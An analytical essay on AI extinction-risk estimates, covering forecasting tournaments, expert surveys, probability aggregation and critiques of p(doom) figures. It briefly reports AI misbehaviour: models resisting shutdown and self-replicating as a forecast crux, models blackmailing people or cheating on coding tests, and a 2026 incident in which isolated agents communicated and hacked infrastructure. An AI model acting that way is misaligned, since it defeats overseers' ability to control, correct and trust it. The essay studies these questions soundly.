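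Kauk thinks the models' 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Language models learn from largely the same texts, including the AI Impacts results and the news stories about them. In Kauk's study 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he notes that more may have done so in reasoning he didn't analyse. Agreement among 241 independent answers would be some evidence for a figure near 10%, because separate errors tend to cancel out. If the models took the number from the same articles, their answers together are little more evidence than a single answer.

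Human respondents aren't fully independent either, since they read the same news and AI Impacts' invitations link to its earlier surveys. But their answers to this question range from 0% to 100%, so they aren't all repeating one figure.

Given this agreement, people who ask a chatbot about extinction are likely to get a number near 10%, with no sign that researchers are deeply divided. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans don't have.

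One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as an echo of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Perhaps the better models understand more about what AI can do, but they may just have absorbed more of what people have written about it. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that more capable models are better at recognizing the danger. Kauk suggests leaving the published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether it still answers 10%.

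## The forecasting tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists in global risks and people with a proven record in forecasting argued for months about whether humanity would survive the century. AI Impacts records what researchers think but doesn't make them defend it, whereas the tournament's organisers wanted to see whether the two groups would move closer once they had heard each other's reasons. They also collected dozens of shorter-range forecasts that could be scored later.

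### Who took part and how it worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The organisers found them through research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered ten prizes of $2,000 for filling in the entry survey, and accurate answers improved the chances of winning.

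The tournament ran from June to the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Participants discussed the questions in teams, with experts and superforecasters kept apart, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's written arguments and made its final revisions.

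Tournaments can award prizes for accuracy when questions resolve within a few years, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had also warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is so slow. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the most. If the experts' median was 3%, a participant who had predicted a median of 2% would do better than one who had predicted 10%, whatever either of them thought of the danger.

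Reciprocal scoring is useful if people who are good at predicting others' judgements also have good judgement themselves. There is some evidence for this on short-range questions, but none yet on long-range ones. The organisers also offered bonuses for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a financial reason to share good arguments.

### What they estimated

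The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the headline figures for all causes together. The full report also breaks them down by cause. These are medians for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
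| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% (nuclear experts) | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The AI question counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

People often quote the 6% and 1% as estimates of the risk from AI, which doubles the AI experts' figure and nearly triples the superforecasters'. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this mistake when speaking from memory in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, although he had described the same numbers correctly earlier in the conversation.

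The institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the nuclear experts' estimate of extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So the dispute can't only be about AI. Either specialists in a danger know something that generalists miss, or people who already think the world is fragile are more likely to specialize in such dangers.

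There is some evidence for the second possibility. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual. The 3% is the median of a few dozen self-selected people and shouldn't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general, though none of this shows that the experts' estimates are wrong.

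### Why so few people changed their minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views.

The superforecasters' most common argument was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. Two million people live in the Sahara, and thousands more belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. The worried side replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of and could kill people without hunting them. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting.

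No experiment in 2022 could have settled that exchange. Each side could grant that the other's story was coherent and still find it improbable.

The participants also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most of his colleagues, wrote that many of them saw recent progress as more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A participant from the less worried camp complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

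Responses to a survey after the tournament suggest that timing explains much of the gap. Participants answered on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200. The median among about two dozen AI experts rose from 2% to 6% for 2100, and was 7% for 2200. The experts' figure for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' at the start and six times once everyone assumed AGI, while their figure for 2200 was only a little more than twice as high. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, but the gap shrinks so much that the disagreement is unlikely to be only about whether AI would be dangerous.

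Participants also blamed the format. McCluskey said the discussion covered 59 questions and had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply to a comment. The tournament had been running for months by the time the experts met the superforecasters, and posting was optional. A biologist who thought new techniques made some novel ways of killing people possible couldn't describe them, because the organisers had a policy against spreading dangerous information.

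Some criticism was harsher. The organisers had apparently counted one participant as a superforecaster, but he said he wasn't really one. He also said that a member of his group believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant recalled someone who estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. These anecdotes make it harder to treat the group's median as the product of months of careful thought, although a few absurd answers don't change a median much.

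In the published paper, Karger and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that forecasts didn't move because participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing it impartially. Doing so carries less risk of embarrassment when the answers won't be known for decades. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the people most worried about AI expect the danger to come later.

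### A second attempt, with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study on AI alone, bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about it. The study was an adversarial collaboration, which opponents carry out together after agreeing on what would count as evidence. Karger put the starting estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25% for the "concerned" group and 0.1% for the "sceptical" group. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports final estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

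The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate. Few people who speak publicly about AI risk have named a question like this that would change their own estimate.

The crux that mattered to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the concerned group considerably more worried and raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave it only a 1% chance. If their numbers were consistent, the absence of such a finding would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, so they expected the question to change their view very little by 2030.

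The concerned group also named an officially declared war between major powers that lasts at least a year. As Karger reads it, such a war would lead governments to spend heavily on AI, as the Second World War did with nuclear weapons, and so raise the risk in several ways.

The two groups' estimates differed by more than twenty percentage points, and participants expected even the best crux to reduce that gap by only about one. The groups mostly expected the same things to happen by 2030, or would interpret events in ways that left their estimates unchanged.

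Karger had hoped that the dispute came down to different short-term expectations, because events would then settle it. He concluded that the evidence pointed instead to different long-term expectations and broader differences in worldview, such as how well institutions respond to new dangers. He also used the study to answer the complaint that participants in the tournament hadn't engaged with each other properly. The study's 22 participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and could explain each other's arguments, but they still hardly changed their minds. This is a fair reply to the claim that shallow discussion caused the deadlock, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters of 2022 had understood the arguments. The institute had also picked the 22 because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

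The two groups differed less on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. A sceptic who gives a 30% chance of such an outcome thinks there is more time, which is a very different message for the public from saying that AI is safe.

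### What the institute could score

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups. On AI, the experts and the superforecasters had both expected slower progress. The table shows the probability that each gave to the result that actually occurred:

| Test of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
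|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four tests, each of which favours them by only two to four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that is far too high because the results are not independent. They all depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so an expert who was right about that would have been right on all four. Even so, the group less worried about AI underestimated its progress more badly.

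Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

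Individually, members of neither group beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where such rules are hard to beat. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't reliably beat extending the trend.

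The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose extinction estimates deserve more trust. They sorted the participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not systematically more or less worried about extinction than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

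Neither worried people nor sceptics can therefore claim that the forecasters who have proved right so far share their view. The test was small, with 38 questions over three years and only some of them about AI, so it is not strong evidence that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, is a poor reason to prefer the low estimates. It gave the institute an earlier reason to side with them, because in both groups the participants who scored better gave lower probabilities of extinction. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom knew one another and had been discussing forecasts for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. It has since turned out that participants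 who were better at predicting actual outcomes did not give lower probabilities of extinction.

### The panel of 2026

In 2025 the institute began a regular survey of a new group of forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey's purpose as mapping what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why. Superforecasters answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

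One question used METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to both year-end forecasts.

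Both groups had thus underestimated AI again, or at least its progress in the first half of the year. But the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected one by 2030. The two groups nearly agreed on AGI. Each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the demanding definition they used, AGI is a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

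The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had barely changed anyone's views. The most likely reason for the change is that the superforecasters saw AI improve, and forecasters with their reputation should respond to that kind of evidence.

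These are different people from those in the tournament, with a different mix of experts, so the figures can't show that any particular sceptic has changed their mind. The questions also weren't about extinction, and someone can expect much faster progress and still believe that people will keep control of AI. In the same round, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

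### Whom to believe

The tournament gives some reason to have preferred the AI experts in 2022 for predictions about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, and a better reason to start such predictions from the trend line. By 2026 the two groups give similar answers to these questions, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Extinction is a harder question, partly because it isn't clear who the experts are. Someone can know how to train a language model without knowing how a war between humans and machines would go, or how easily a pathogen could reach remote islands. Superforecasters may well know more about how states and armies behave. But much of their skill lies in finding a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens, and there is no such set for machines more capable than people. Their track record also covers forecasts of at most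 two years ahead, while this question runs to 2100.

The wording of the questions may have influenced both groups too. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate for extinction from AI was 22%, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. Other critics asked whether the "1 in X" format would have lowered the tournament's estimates as it did the public's. An employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on people with settled views or practice with probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested this. Karger concedes that nobody yet knows how to get reliable estimates of very unlikely events, and that all the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

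Neither group has earned enough trust on extinction for an outsider to adopt its estimate without further thought. A speaker who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% should give both figures, and should say that they come from the same tournament and date from before ChatGPT.

The disagreement affected people's priorities less than one might expect. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers facing humanity. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when the survey after the tournament asked them to distribute $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything.

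## The argument that extinction probabilities should not guide policy

Some critics of the tournament think governments should disregard both the 0.38% and the 3% figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but they think its numbers mostly measure how much the participants worry.

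They republished the essay in September 2026. By then, p(doom) had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the new preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that the estimates have become no more rigorous in two years. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they favour numerical forecasts on most subjects. Narayanan even advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want policymakers to understand that p(doom) estimates, unlike most forecasts governments receive, don't come from a tested method.

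A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past cases, derive a number from a theory, or appeal to her record of past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI, and that a state needs a better justification before it limits people's freedom.

### No similar cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing comparisons is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and helped to organise the tournament, has pointed out that one could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species,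 the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Defenders of forecasting reply that forecasters have given useful probabilities for other events that looked unprecedented. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of political events. States have often invaded their neighbours, which gives forecasters precedents that they lack for losing control of a superintelligence.

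A better reply is that people can find contradictions in numerical estimates that they would miss in verbal ones. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. If she had only called the risk "negligible", neither she nor anyone else would have noticed the contradiction. The check needs no past cases, although it can't tell her which of her numbers to change.

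Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Lacking one is a reason to give a very wide range for the probability of extinction. A forecaster could honestly give a range from one in a million to one in ten, but it would be of little use to a finance ministry.

### No tested theory

Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists can estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable laws. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker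 than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

Without a theory, forecasters often split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. This at least makes their assumptions visible. But the final figure can depend as much on how they combine the estimates as on the estimates themselves.

### How one survey gave both 18.7% and 1.6%

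In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, held a contest for arguments that would change its view of AI risk. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe once someone has built AGI, and counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered with *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He surveyed 42 people in the AI risk community on the six steps in a model of AI risk he adapted from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

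| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets into a position to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
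| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% |

(The third step is there because the survey asked only about AI that is out of control, not about misuse.)

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which is the 5,000th root of their product.

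A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and for each step two equally credible experts say 90% and 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. Picking one expert's answer for each step gives eight equally likely combinations:

| Number of 10% answers | Combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 72.9% |
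| 1 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of the eight is still 12.5%, but the median is 4.5% and the geometric mean is 2.7%. A single low answer makes the product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Most combinations therefore give a low risk, and a few very high ones raise the mean.

Uncertainty about the steps didn't lower the mean in Bates's survey either. When the values for each step are picked independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. His figure fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because he reported a different kind of average.

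Someone who has to act on a single probability should use the arithmetic mean. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, you should treat the chance of catastrophe as about 20%, although the geometric mean is only 2%. Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and says the spread matters more than any average. He concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that if we don't, the risk is much higher than most people expect. He would therefore spend more on finding out which world we live in, and that advice is sensible regardless of the average used.

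Picking answers at random also creates combinations that may not match any respondent's beliefs. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also tend to think that a misaligned AI would be hard to stop, and the method removes that correlation. Bates warns that his result depends on the structure of the model, in which every step has to happen.

The same issue came up among readers of AI as Normal Technology. One multiplied the probabilities of five steps (95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%) and got a risk of about 1%. Another replied that there are many routes to disaster and many companies building AI. Ten independent routes with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of 9.6%. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for doom to occur. With four independent ways to survive, the risk is 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing, and 66% if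 each has a 90% chance. People inclined to list obstacles to doom will tend to get lower numbers than people who list obstacles to survival.

### Whether a track record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They argue that a forecaster's good record on other subjects can't settle which estimates to trust, just as skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible about aliens landing next year.

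They also claim that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores reliably showed who was better.

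That number is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. It is therefore possible to catch people who exaggerate small risks, but nobody has hundreds of independent questions that resemble extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the case that matters to them.

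They suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In AI safety circles, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They leave out reasons people might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. This may be a good rule for making laws, but it is a poor way to estimate a risk. They also advise anyone who insists on using the tournament's numbers to prefer those of the superforecasters, whose forecasts of AI progress have since proved less accurate than the AI experts' forecasts.

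### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state, unlike someone betting on a horse, must give reasons for the restrictions it places on people, because a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if it forbids companies to publish AI models that anyone can download, it owes an explanation to the people who would have used them.

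Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, add that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They still favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, such as making society more resilient to misuse of AI.

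Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers make the public debate worse. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times the figure they would call optimistic. They strongly disagree with the 22-word statement on AI extinction risk from 2023, which gave no number, but they prefer its bluntness to a numerical estimate.

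The most damaging reply came from a reader who pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

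Another reader argued that governments can't avoid judging how likely a danger is, because they have to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $10 billion research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that the US government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 34,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, or the programme less effective, even if it never estimates either one.

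People who distrust the numbers make such judgements too. Axios reports that LeCun calls any p(doom) a wild guess but also says doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities and are describing what they see as the median outcome. But a description of the median outcome would leave out a catastrophe even if it had a 40% chance of happening.

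The cost calculation works better for spending than for bans. A government that doesn't think the danger is small might still reject a ban because it believes it has no right to impose one on such weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here. Some of their readers replied that if an alien spaceship landed, people would expect the government to keep its passengers away from the public until it knew more, even without any data on aliens. But everyone could see the spaceship, whereas people still disagree about whether superintelligence is coming.

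An estimate therefore needs to be more reliable when the measure it supports demands a greater sacrifice. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He has no evidence for the 0.1%, but it could be a thousand times too high and still justify some mathematicians' time. Such an estimate would be a bad basis for closing down an industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor rightly worry that when billions of lives are at stake, the same arithmetic can seem to justify almost anything.

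A reader of Hanania thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for much the same policies, since both are far too high. If that is right, governments don't need a precise number, but they need to know whether the risk is nearer to one in fifty or one in a million, and they can't learn that from the existing estimates. Another reader noticed that some people who give low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict AI, in which case their estimates can't be used to argue against restricting it.

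### Claims that nobody can check

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the more basic objection that claims like a 10% chance of extinction are unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified. She adds that nobody has given a concrete example of how superintelligence would lead to doom. Both points appear in udn's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Guardian. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calls such forecasts "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

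Khlaaf is right about the percentages, since ten more years of survival would barely distinguish a 1% forecast from a 10% one. But her objection applies equally to the claim that AI will never kill everyone, which only everyone's death could refute. There can also be evidence for or against a claim that nobody can test directly. Scientists accept that a large enough asteroid would end civilization because they have tested the parts of that claim, although nobody can test the whole.

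Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, say that no part of the case for doom has been tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They begin by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in whether the book is right.

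In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's give an AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that an AI more powerful than humans would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that the book's main chapter cites almost no research on real models to support this, relying instead on a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented company. The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour, including models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail and cheat, so this behaviour is not evidence of alien motives.

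Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away good behaviour. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little, since its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The charge is partly fair. Friendly behaviour is weak evidence if developers have trained for it, and misbehaviour despite that training is stronger evidence. But weak evidence still counts, so if blackmail raises Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in their theory, a series of models that don't blackmail anyone has to lower it a little. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem, because language models learn from human writing, and almost any harmful thing a model does will resemble something a person has done.

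Yudkowsky and Soares's main answer, given in their book, is that developers can test their ideas only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas must then work on the first try on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Readers who defended them on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so both sides would expect not to see it today. One reader thought the argument about alien motives was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. If so, it isn't reassuring that models misbehave in human ways.

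Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates weak AI from strong AI. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where developers can notice problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the failures of weaker systems will teach developers enough to make stronger ones safe, and that question can be at least partly answered before any catastrophe.

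### Predictions that could fail earlier

| Claim | What would count against it before any catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI will one day kill everyone | nothing |
| AI will never kill everyone | nothing conclusive |
| Training gives models goals that nobody intended | models keep to the intended goals in situations very unlike their training |
| Safety fixes stop working as models get stronger | misbehaviour keeps getting rarer in stronger models, even when they can't tell that it is a test |
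| Developers will notice and fix dangerous failures in time | developers repeatedly miss serious failures |

An incident in July 2026 bears on the last of these. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and hacked both OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. This counts against Barnett and colleagues' confidence that developers will see problems as they arise. But people did find out, and nobody died. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. The incident would have been a better test if each side had said in advance what it would conclude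 from such an event.

Some people rule out any such test. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the co-author of the 2024 essay) puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Asked whether an incident far more shocking than the July hack could change his mind, he says he already expects much crazier things. By the rules of probability, no evidence can change an estimate of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, and the same holds for an estimate of exactly 100%.

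Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which people can check within a few years, but warn that these forecasts often define abilities too weakly. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather see forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending.

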